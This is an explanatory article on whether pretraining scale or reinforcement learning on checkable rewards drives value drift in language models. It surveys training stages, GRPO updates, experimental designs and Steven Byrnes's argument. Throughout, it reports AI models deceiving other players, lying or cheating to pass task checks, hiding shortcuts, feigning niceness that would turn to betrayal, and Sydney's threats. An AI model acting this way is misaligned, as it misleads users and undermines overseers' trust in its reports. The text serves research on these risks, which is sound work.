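# Pretraining scale and reinforcement-learned reasoning as causes of value drift in language models

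## How the models are trained and how the two drivers can be told apart

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Later stages turn the predictor into an assistant. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, many developers have also used large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful attempts more likely.

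After this training, a model behaves as if it had values. It tells the truth or distorts it, refuses some requests, and shares or keeps the money in an economic game. Value drift is a change in the values a model expresses or acts on, between sizes, generations or training stages. Two suspected causes of drift away from human values are the scale of pretraining and the reinforcement learning at the end of training. They are hard to tell apart because developers tend to change both at once.

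### The training stages

Most companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models. It also released the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the family, which has models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

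In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Lowering that loss means imitating the writers better, whoever they were, and the loss is calculated the same way for a threat as for an apology. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. For the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining and the two short stages after it took about 47 of the 56 days of training. Scale, as a driver of drift, refers to the number of parameters and the number of pretraining tokens.

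**Midtraining** uses the same training signal on a narrower selection of text. Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on a batch of long documents. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. A base model is no longer quite a pure imitation of people, because its training text can include other models' writing. The Olmo team deliberately included worked reasoning written by other models in the midtraining mix. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the Chinese company DeepSeek added no synthetic text to the pretraining of its V3 base model, but that the crawled web pages still contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

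**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** also trains a model by imitation, using chosen responses to prompts. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, trained on about 2.3 million examples. Much of their reasoning came from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. About 90,000 of the prompts concerned safety, so SFT is one of the stages where a model learns what to refuse. The team also filtered out examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, which suggests that a model can learn values as well as methods from the reasoning it imitates.

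**Preference optimization** trains a model on pairs of responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, usually with the model from before this stage as the reference point. For most assistants, the preferred response is the one that people chose or that a reward model trained on people's choices scored higher. Olmo 3 Think instead used 200,000 pairs that each matched an answer from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, with one from a very weak model, Qwen3 0.6B. The team assumed that the stronger model's answer was better without comparing the two. A chat model is one that has been through SFT and preference optimization but not large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

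In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)**, the model writes its own answers and a checker scores them, so it has no text to copy. The Olmo checker compares mathematics answers with a reference answer and runs tests on code. The result is a reasoning-trained model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Not all of the rewards are strictly verifiable, because about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the Olmo mixture are general chat, for which another language model gives a score between 0 and 1.

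SFT followed by reinforcement learning is now the dominant recipe for reasoning models, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Readers can't tell from the label "reasoning-trained" how much each part contributed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, for example, had most of its mathematical skill before RLVR, the last stage. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 57.6% after SFT, 62.7% after preference optimization and 64.6% after RLVR.

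### One step of reinforcement learning

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the model receives one mathematics question and writes eight separate answers to it. Three are correct and earn a reward of 1. Five are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward of the group is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting it gives each answer its advantage:

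- each correct answer: 1 − 0.375 = +0.625
- each wrong answer: 0 − 0.375 = −0.375

The update then makes the tokens of the three correct answers more probable and those of the five wrong answers less probable, in proportion to their advantages. The advantages sum to zero, so an answer becomes more probable only if it scores above the average for its question. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. The Olmo team discards such groups.

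The original version of the algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives this formula for right-or-wrong rewards. In this example the standard deviation is 0.48, so the advantages become about +1.29 and −0.77. On a harder question with only one correct answer in eight, that answer would get +2.65 instead of +0.875. Ettinger and colleagues leave the division out because it gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

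Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the model. A clipping rule stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it has shifted by more than a set proportion from its value when the model wrote the answer. Many versions also add a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. Neither does much to keep the model close to its original values. In the DeepSeek runs, the penalty was small, and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. The Olmo team dropped the penalty.

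A check on arithmetic could change a model's values because every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, including tokens that have nothing to do with the arithmetic. If two of the three correct answers and one of the five wrong ones contain a flattering remark, the advantages attached to flattery add up to 0.625 + 0.625 − 0.375 = +0.875, and flattery becomes more likely. If all eight answers flatter, the sum is zero. So training systematically strengthens a trait that correlates with reward within the groups. This applies only to the training prompts. The same parameters also produce the model's behaviour everywhere else, and only experiments can show how far the effect carries over to, say, a question about lying to a friend.

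DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows the effects of reinforcement learning almost in isolation. Guo and colleagues started from the V3 base model, skipped SFT, and rewarded only correct answers and a required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which the reward did not penalize. When the team later added a reward for keeping to one language, the reasoning became easier to read but performance fell slightly.

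### Two senses of "humanlike", and four outcomes

Claims about drift away from human values conflate two senses of "humanlike". A model can be humanlike because it predicts what people do (predictive human-likeness) or because it holds values that people would endorse. If 30% of people lie for money in an experiment, a model that lies 30% of the time matches them perfectly in the predictive sense. A model that never lies matches them less closely, but most people would think better of it.

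*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. It measured a model's human-likeness by correlating how often the model and the people picked each option, across all the ways of presenting the choice. It also compared both the models and the people with an idealized agent that always maximizes expected payoff. The people's choices correlated at only 0.14 with that agent's, partly because the experimenters had picked gambles where people tend not to maximize expected payoff. On a test like this, a model that becomes more coherent will usually look less human, though few would call that change a moral decline.

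Four outcomes recur in research on value drift, and each needs a definition that does not require guessing what happens inside a model.

**Honesty** is how closely what a model tells others matches the information it has, including information about its own actions. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, have models play two-player games and send the other player a message. A model misrepresents its action if it announces one choice and makes another. Taylor and Bergen call this deception only if the false message would help the model toward the goal in its instructions, and make no claim about intent.

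**Compliance** is doing what a request asks rather than refusing. It is desirable for harmless requests but not for dangerous ones, so a single compliance rate can hide both improvement and decline. In one of DeepSeek's safety tests, Guo and colleagues sort responses to risky questions into unsafe answers, safe answers and rejections, so a model cannot get a perfect score by refusing everything.

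**Cooperation** is choosing what benefits the group when a selfish choice would be better for the chooser. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

**Value consistency** is making the same choice when only irrelevant details change. For instance, Ge and colleagues vary the order of the options, find the gap between a model's highest and lowest rate of choosing each option, and subtract the average gap from 1. A model that picks a gamble 90% of the time when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second scores 0.5. A high score doesn't mean the values are good, since a model that always lies is perfectly consistent.

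### Why old and new models are hard to compare

Imagine that a company's newest reasoning model lies more than the chat model it sold two years ago. At least five things have probably changed between them:

- size, in parameters and in pretraining tokens
- the data, which now include more text written by other models
- the amount of reinforcement learning
- reasoning mode, meaning that the new model writes out its reasoning before it answers
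- safety training, which developers revise with each release

Comparing models within one family does not always separate the effects of size from those of training method. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models from the Chinese company Alibaba that range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The two flagship models went through a four-stage process that included reinforcement learning, while the smaller ones learned mainly by imitating larger ones. Comparing the finished models by size therefore also means comparing two kinds of training.

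The problem is easiest to think about as a table with two model sizes and two kinds of training. The lying rates here are invented.

| | Chat model | Reasoning-trained model | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Large | 25% | 45% | +20 points |
| Effect of scale | +5 points | +15 points | |

Scale raises the lying rate by 5 percentage points among the chat models and 15 among the reasoning-trained ones, an average of 10. Reasoning training raises it by 10 points in the small model and 20 in the large one, an average of 15. If the two effects were additive, the large reasoning-trained model would lie 35% of the time (the small chat model's 20%, plus 5 for scale and 10 for reasoning training), but it lies 45% of the time. The extra 10 points are the interaction between scale and reasoning training, meaning that each has a larger effect when the other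 is present.

Comparing only the old small chat model with the new large reasoning model shows a jump from 20% to 45%, but those 25 points could come from scale, training or any blend of the two. Even the full table gives no single correct split, because the interaction belongs to both causes. If we count the change in scale first, scale gets 5 points and training gets 20. If we count the reasoning training first, training gets 10 and scale gets 15. The question of which cause is responsible may therefore not have the kind of answer people want.

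The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in ratios or percentage points. If the fourth rate had been 37.5%, scale would have multiplied lying by 1.25 in both columns, so there would be no interaction in ratios but still one of 2.5 percentage points. Interactions are also hard to measure. Even with 144 trials per cell, the number Taylor and Bergen ran for each condition and model, the 10-point interaction in the invented table would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it could easily be noise. Making the interaction twice its standard error would take around 320 trials per cell. Those trials would still all come from the same four models, and a second training run of the same recipe might turn out differently. Ge and colleagues similarly warn about their own experiment that the effects of several factors can combine in ways that do not add, and that averages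 over them can mislead.

### What each kind of comparison isolates

The available designs vary widely in how many of the five differences they remove. They are listed here from weakest to strongest as evidence about training.

**Comparisons across unrelated models** don't control for any of the many differences between the models. If researchers test 20 models from six companies and find that the better reasoners lie more, they have found a pattern worth explaining, but they can't tell which difference produced it.

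**Sibling models** share a base model but differ in post-training, so comparing them holds size and pretraining data constant. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are siblings, and Taylor and Bergen compare a chat version with a reasoning version from both Qwen and Mistral. These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of learning to reason. R1 differs from V3 by several rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning, and the last round included reward models for helpfulness and safety, with the safety model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. Taylor and Bergen call their sibling evidence correlational and note that reasoning versions usually get more training overall.

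The Olmo 3 models are related in a way their names don't suggest. Ettinger and colleagues started the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, from the SFT checkpoint of the reasoning version rather than from the base model, because this improved its scores. They then gave it further SFT on direct answers, preference optimization and RLVR on about 172,000 prompts. The chat version has therefore been trained both to imitate long reasoning and with reinforcement learning, so a difference between the two models can't be attributed to one having had RLVR and the other not.

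**Switching reasoning mode on and off** compares a model with itself. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that in Qwen3 models, the software turns reasoning off by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn, so the model goes straight to its answer. Because the parameters stay fixed, this comparison isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning better than any other design. It doesn't measure the effect of training, since both modes use the same trained parameters. Turning reasoning off does not return the model to its state before reinforcement learning, and its developers trained that mode too. The switch is most useful alongside a comparison of siblings. If a gap between siblings closes when the reasoning version answers directly, the chain of thought probably caused the gap.

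**Checkpoints of a single run** separate the two drivers more cleanly, because size, base model and earlier data stay the same and the checkpoints differ by only one training stage, or part of one. The Olmo team extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same prompts, and released both versions. They differ almost only in how much reinforcement learning they received.

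Ge and colleagues used Olmo 3 checkpoints in their study of gambles. They found no systematic effect of preference optimization or RLVR, and suggested that the reasoning and chat versions diverge at the initial SFT. This fits the checkpoints, but the chat version went through the reasoning version's SFT before its own SFT on direct answers, so any difference between them at that stage would have to come from the later SFT. For this family, it may be more accurate to say that the chat model moved away from the reasoning model than the reverse.

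**Controlled changes to the reward** are the strongest design. Researchers train copies of one checkpoint on the same prompts for the same number of steps and vary only what earns reward, so any reliable difference between the copies is due to the reward. DeepSeek's comparison of training with and without its language reward is a small example. A good experiment also includes a copy that receives random rewards, because a change that appears in that copy too cannot be attributed to what the reward favoured. The forum post *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* recounts a finding that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the reward was random, although other models did not.

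Experiments like this are expensive, so researchers tend to run them on small models. This again makes the two drivers hard to separate, because reinforcement learning can be less effective in small models. In DeepSeek's early attempts, it brought no meaningful gain on AIME problems in models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. The team got substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more, though it later succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. If a small model shows no value drift, that may only mean that the reinforcement learning had little effect on the model at all.

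### Distilled models

Because reinforcement learning works poorly on many small models, developers usually make small reasoning models by distillation, which means training a small "student" on the output of a large "teacher". Guo and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that they trained by reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, distilling Alibaba's smaller models took a tenth of the computing time of the full process.

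These distilled students write long chains of thought and are called reasoning models, yet many have had no reinforcement learning. If an R1 student lies more than the chat model built on the same base, it is hard to say which driver is responsible. The direct cause is imitation, the same kind of signal as in pretraining. But the student imitated text from a model shaped by reinforcement learning, so it can pick up habits that R1 learned that way. Many comparisons of "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" models don't distinguish models trained with reinforcement learning from models distilled from them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does, listing R1 as a product of reinforcement learning and its students as products of supervised distillation.

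Imitating a teacher and reinforcement learning also overlap in their mechanics. Developers often keep only the teacher answers that pass a check, as the Olmo team did with its code examples. Training on those answers is much like the part of a GRPO step that makes successful answers more likely, except that the answers come from the teacher and the training doesn't make failed answers less likely. In on-policy distillation, which Alibaba also used for its smaller models, the student writes its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, as in imitation.

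Distillation seriously complicates the table of invented lying rates. In practice the small reasoning-trained model is often distilled, while the large one has had reinforcement learning directly. An apparent interaction between reasoning training and model size could therefore be a difference between distillation and direct reinforcement learning. One test would be to distil two students from the same teacher, one from a checkpoint before the teacher's reinforcement learning and one from a checkpoint after it. If only the second student drifts, the drift began with the teacher's reinforcement learning, even though the student had none itself.

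## The view that imitation keeps values human and reinforcement learning erodes them

A model that imitates people should behave roughly as people do, faults included. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens whatever behavior scores well, without a human example to copy. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases one of the most developed arguments about value drift on this contrast. He set it out in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and extended it later in 2026.

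Byrnes worries mainly about a kind of AI that does not exist yet, which would learn its behaviour from reward alone. He thinks today's language models are much safer because most of what they can do comes from imitation. But he expects them to become less nice as developers add more reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Imitation, reward and dilution

Byrnes asks how an AI can do anything impressive, since random actions would almost never succeed. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, where the system does what a skilled person would do in a similar situation. The other is what he calls consequentialism, where the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning tends to produce consequentialist systems. Byrnes expects them to be ruthless by default, because a system searching for the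 highest score will use any means that works. He argues that even a rule against lying turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

The GRPO step described earlier shows how this could happen. An answer that passes by deceiving the checker gets the same positive advantage as an honest correct one. Training can therefore reinforce deception without anyone intending it, as long as deception can sometimes pass the check.

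*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the effect on values with three pie charts, which Byrnes calls oversimplified. They divide a model's behaviour into lasting niceness, treacherous niceness that would turn to betrayal once betrayal became advantageous, and a remainder of incoherent or grumpy behaviour. After pretraining, lasting niceness far outweighs the treacherous kind, because people who act kindly in internet text don't usually turn out to be plotting. Training on human preferences then shrinks the remainder but doesn't change the ratio between the two kinds of niceness, because raters can't tell them apart. RLVR selects for success at tasks by any means, so the treacherous share grows and the other two shrink.

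Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, in which developers gain competence but worsen the ratio. Checkers that are harder to fool would reduce how much the ratio worsens for a given gain in competence, and techniques such as inoculation prompting might too. He does not know whether the worsening can be eliminated.

Byrnes's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, often called Sydney, which made death threats. He believes its training was pure imitation (pretraining and supervised fine-tuning), though his source is a comment by another forum writer. He considers Sydney badly misaligned, but in a recognizably human way. He sees a different kind of misbehaviour, lying or cheating to get a task done, in later reasoning models.

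This contrast fits his view but is weak evidence for it. Sydney and the later models differ in almost everything, including size, data and the tasks people give them, and a chatbot that mostly makes conversation has few chances to cheat on a task. Sydney also shows that staying within "the human distribution" is little reassurance, because that distribution includes threats as well as kindness. Byrnes adds that the training text contains a lot of fiction, and that a model may not generalize from it as a person would.

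### Counting the contribution of imitation in bits

How far dilution has gone depends partly on how much of a model comes from each kind of training. Byrnes measures this by how much each stage raises the probability of success at a task. Each doubling of the probability counts as one bit. In his made-up example, a model with random parameters has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of success, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and RLVR raises it to 90%:

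- imitation: log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁰⁰) = log₂(10⁹⁷) = 97 × 3.32 ≈ 322 bits
- RLVR: log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) = log₂(900) ≈ 9.8 bits

Imitation accounts for about 97% of the total. An earlier version in *Foom & Doom 2* starts with a success rate of 10⁻⁵⁰, which rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on preferences and 30% after RLVR. These steps add about 156, 3.3 and 4.9 bits, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the total in that version. Byrnes stresses that RLVR still matters a great deal in practice, since a tool that works 90% of the time is far more useful than one that works 0.1% of the time.

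The result depends heavily on the starting point. A model that chooses at random among 100,000 tokens has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of writing one particular 20-token answer, and much of the credit for raising that chance is for producing language at all. If RLVR starts from a probability of 0.1%, it can be credited with at most 10 bits, because a probability cannot exceed 1. On any task that requires fluent sentences, imitation will therefore always get more credit than RLVR.

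The count is also a poor measure of changes in values. Suppose a base model lies in 1% of its answers to one kind of question, and reinforcement learning raises the rate to 90%. That change amounts to log₂(90), or about 6.5 bits, yet it makes a mostly honest model mostly dishonest on those questions.

Byrnes's second argument is about information. In imitation, the model learns something from every token. In RLVR, an answer thousands of tokens long may earn a single right-or-wrong reward, which carries at most one bit. He estimates that even if RLVR took half the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. When a reader asked why companies would then spend so much on RLVR, Byrnes replied that they badly want the small change it makes. Distillation would be a cheaper way to get that change, but it requires a model that already has the ability.

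Byrnes's third argument is that models' chains of thought are mostly legible, despite some odd vocabulary in the reasoning of models such as OpenAI's o3. Most RLVR rewards depend on the final answer, so they don't encourage readable reasoning. If reinforcement learning had thoroughly remade a model, its reasoning might look like random tokens. Byrnes infers that RLVR has changed models much less than imitation has.

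Legibility is a less direct measure than this suggests, because readable reasoning may partly reflect developers' efforts to preserve it. DeepSeek, for instance, rewarded its model for keeping to one language, and many models go through supervised fine-tuning on readable reasoning before reinforcement learning.

### Whether RLVR adds abilities

If RLVR mostly makes a model better at choosing among things it could already do, that would support Byrnes's claim about where abilities come from. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all.

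*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained versions solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. To rule out lucky guesses, the team read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. Unlike RLVR, distillation did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

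ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia paper and the best-known contrary result, reports that longer reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models never solve, however many attempts the base models get. A reader of *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* argues that other studies missed this because they trained too briefly or let the model's answers become too uniform.

Byrnes is open to the ProRL result but thinks the paper does not prove it. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so it will fail in any feasible number of attempts. If RLVR raises the success rate per step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The trained model can solve a problem that its base model never would, although the base model could already do every step. In this example RLVR supplies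 65 bits rather than 10. Byrnes replies that a random model's chance of completing such a long solution is lower still, so he still gives imitation most of the credit.

*ProRL* and the study by Yue and colleagues date from before companies scaled up RLVR, and Byrnes himself warns against relying on them. Several groups ran new tests in 2026. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO, without SFT, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that generates text with the base model but uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differ, which happens at about 4% of positions.

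| Share of problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| RL-trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappears by 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues found. In the main experiment, the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain at one attempt, so most of the benefit comes from a few decisions. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut its accuracy by more than half. The trained model seems to have learned when to stop and check, which fits Byrnes's view that RLVR refines the choice among known strategies.

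The same experiments weaken another piece of Byrnes's evidence, a 2025 result by Aayush Karan and Yilun Du. Karan and Du made base models rival RLVR-trained ones by using power sampling, which favours answers that are already most likely under the base model. Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered only 18 to 27% of the gain on an easier mathematics test and gave no consistent gain on AIME problems.

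*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after brief reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also suggests that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

The evidence is more mixed for agents, which are models that take actions such as running searches. *KARL* (2026) reports that an RL-trained search agent scored higher with the best of two attempts than its base model did with the best of 16. That is a large gain, but 16 attempts are too few to show that training added a new ability. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model solved 29.6% of the problems with four attempts, nearly as many as the base model solved with 16, but it had no lead when both models had 256.

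Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave agents 64 attempts at each of 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first. The RL-trained agent solved five questions that the base model never solved and failed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between RL and SFT on the same training problems is stronger. The RL-trained agent solved nine questions that the SFT agent did not and failed one that the SFT agent solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The SFT agent, which was trained to imitate expert searches, also solved fewer of these questions than the base model, so imitation does not always preserve a model's abilities.

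Ordinary RLVR struggles to go beyond its base model partly because a group of answers that all fail adds nothing to the update. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit, in which a method that uses only the correctness of final answers may need, in the worst case, exponentially many rewards to improve much on the base model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome the limit in five models. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Byrnes could fairly count this result in his favour, because the new material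 came from imitating a teacher.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RLVR adds abilities depends on the state of the base model. If the model already produces full solutions occasionally, RLVR makes them more frequent. If it can do each step but almost never completes the chain, RLVR may teach it to combine the steps, provided it succeeds often enough to earn some reward. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first. Byrnes's 20-step problem is an example of the second case. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes much the same mechanism, in which RLVR makes the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve until it can chain them together, and calls the result a novel capability. Byrnes would not call it that, so part of this dispute is over what counts as a novel capability.

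The dispute matters less for values, because a model's values are largely about how often it does one thing rather than another. A base model has read about many kinds of lies, so RLVR can make it dishonest just by making lying more frequent. In the earlier example, the lying rate rises from 1% to 90%, but the base model would already lie at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. A pass@256 test of lying would show little difference between the two models, even though they behave very differently in ordinary use. So showing that RLVR only reweights existing behaviour doesn't show that it leaves a model's values intact.

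### Small changes with large effects

Readers of Byrnes's argument made a similar objection. One wrote that pretraining may supply nearly all the information in a model, but most of that information is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for. Goals and dispositions might take very little information to specify and still determine whether a model is safe.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the useful part of an RLVR update can be very simple. A model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. For each matrix, the team subtracted the values before training from the values after, and broke the difference into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. They kept only the strongest pattern, called the rank-1 part, scaled it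 up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the full change has about 16.8 million entries, but the rank-1 part needs only about 8,200 numbers.

Across 13 models and 10 training algorithms, the rebuilt models kept an average of 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Cai, Cao and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but their ratio compares total accuracy, which gives a slightly higher figure. If training raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, a rebuilt model at 99.17% of the final score would recover about 98% of the gain. Either way, a very simple change to the parameters can nearly double a model's score on a hard test, so the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

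That study did not measure values, and its result can support either side. A simple change might be enough to alter a model's goals, or it might improve reasoning and leave nearly everything else alone. The updates from SFT and distillation were 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning, and no single pattern accounted for their benefit. If the size of the change determined value drift, imitation at the end of training would be a bigger danger than reinforcement learning. The behaviours that training favours probably matter more than the size of the change.

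Byrnes concedes that facts about bakeries have nothing to do with alignment, but says pretraining also supplies goal-like patterns, which come from people. A base model that reads "I'm cold" may continue with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, such continuations can become real goal-seeking. He can't work out from first principles how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes these patterns, so he looks at observed behaviour instead. He considers it a bad sign because if a comparatively small amount of RLVR already causes visible lying and cheating, more should cause worse. This inference is reasonable, but it implies that RLVR's low share of bits never offered much protection.

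The argument from legible reasoning has a similar gap. A reader pointed out that a chain of thought can stay readable while leaving out steps or misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Byrnes accepts this and makes a narrower claim, that RLVR cannot have totally transformed a model that still reasons in ordinary language. He compares a teenager's first notes on number theory with the notes she writes years later as a mathematician, which her younger self could not have followed. That comparison is about how much a model's concepts have changed, but its motives could change while its reasoning stayed readable, because a plan to deceive a user can be written in clear English.

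Another objection comes from a commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, who expects that developers can keep niceness from fading by instilling a good character in a model and reinforcing it as the model learns. Byrnes replies that a system that keeps learning far beyond human knowledge needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. He thinks this standard would amount to an objective, and that enough training on it would override whatever the model learned from people. The commenter answers that character training could be a permanent part of that objective. Neither has an experiment that settles the matter, and Byrnes's reply concerns a kind of open-ended learning that he thinks language models cannot do.

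### What the view predicts

Byrnes does not say how value drift should vary with model size, but his argument fairly clearly implies that size alone should not make a model ruthless. A larger base model imitates its training text more accurately, so it should be at least as humanlike as a small one, vices included. Size could still make a model ruthless indirectly, because reinforcement learning often has more effect on large models. Finished models might then drift more as they grow even though their base models do not.

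The view predicts more directly that drift grows with the amount of RLVR, so later checkpoints of a run should lie and cheat more than earlier ones, mainly where this helps them score. A general loss of coherence, or bad temper like Sydney's, would not fit this prediction. Byrnes doesn't say how quickly RLVR dilutes the influence of imitation, so a short run without drift would be only weak evidence against his view. A long run without drift would be much stronger evidence, provided that the model could have passed the reward check by cheating.

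If Byrnes is right, a reasoning-trained model should be less honest and less considerate than its chat sibling when those qualities get in the way of the task. He also counts imitating an RL-trained model's reasoning as reinforcement learning, so he would expect models distilled from such a model to drift too. This makes his view harder to refute by comparing siblings alone. For a sharper test, researchers could train one copy of a base model on solutions written by people and another on an RL-trained model's solutions to the same problems. He would expect the second copy to drift further from human values.

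## The view that values are fixed before reinforcement learning begins

Before reinforcement learning starts, a model already refuses some requests, leans one way or another on immigration, and has some idea of how an AI assistant behaves. Several research groups have found that such habits largely survive later training, and that pretraining, midtraining and SFT set most of a model's values. If they are right, Byrnes overestimates how fast reinforcement learning dilutes what a model learned from people. In that case, if a new model seems less humane than an old one, the first place to look for the cause is the text it learned to imitate.

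Some of these researchers think pretraining matters most, and others think SFT does. The two claims can conflict, because if SFT can quickly replace a model's values, pretraining did not fix them in place.

### How a reward can leave early habits in place

Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, shows why a model's starting point could matter so much using a toy model with three possible behaviours, two of which earn the same reward. Suppose an AI can solve a coding task and admit its shortcuts, solve it and hide them, or fail. Both solutions earn 1 and failure earns 0. Each behaviour has a score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. A training step changes each score by the behaviour's probability times its advantage.

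If the AI starts by admitting its shortcuts 20% of the time, hiding them 10% of the time and failing 70% of the time, the average reward is 0.3 and the changes are:

- admitting: 0.2 × 0.7 = +0.14
- hiding: 0.1 × 0.7 = +0.07
- failing: 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21

Admitting was twice as likely as hiding before the step and 2 × *e*^0.07, or about 2.15, times as likely afterwards, although both earned the same reward. Geodesic Research proves that this ratio keeps growing as long as the AI sometimes fails, and calls the pattern "rich-get-richer". Chance also affects the outcome, because real training samples only a few answers at a time. In simulations that started with two equally likely solutions, some runs ended up with one and some with the other.

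An AI might complete its training tasks to help the user or to collect the reward. If both motives work equally well in training, training strengthens whichever was more common at the start, and the difference shows only in new situations where the motives lead to different actions.

In the toy model, reinforcement learning changes values by exaggerating whichever habit was already more common. Geodesic Research offers the toy model as an aid to intuition and says it does not prove that language models behave the same way.

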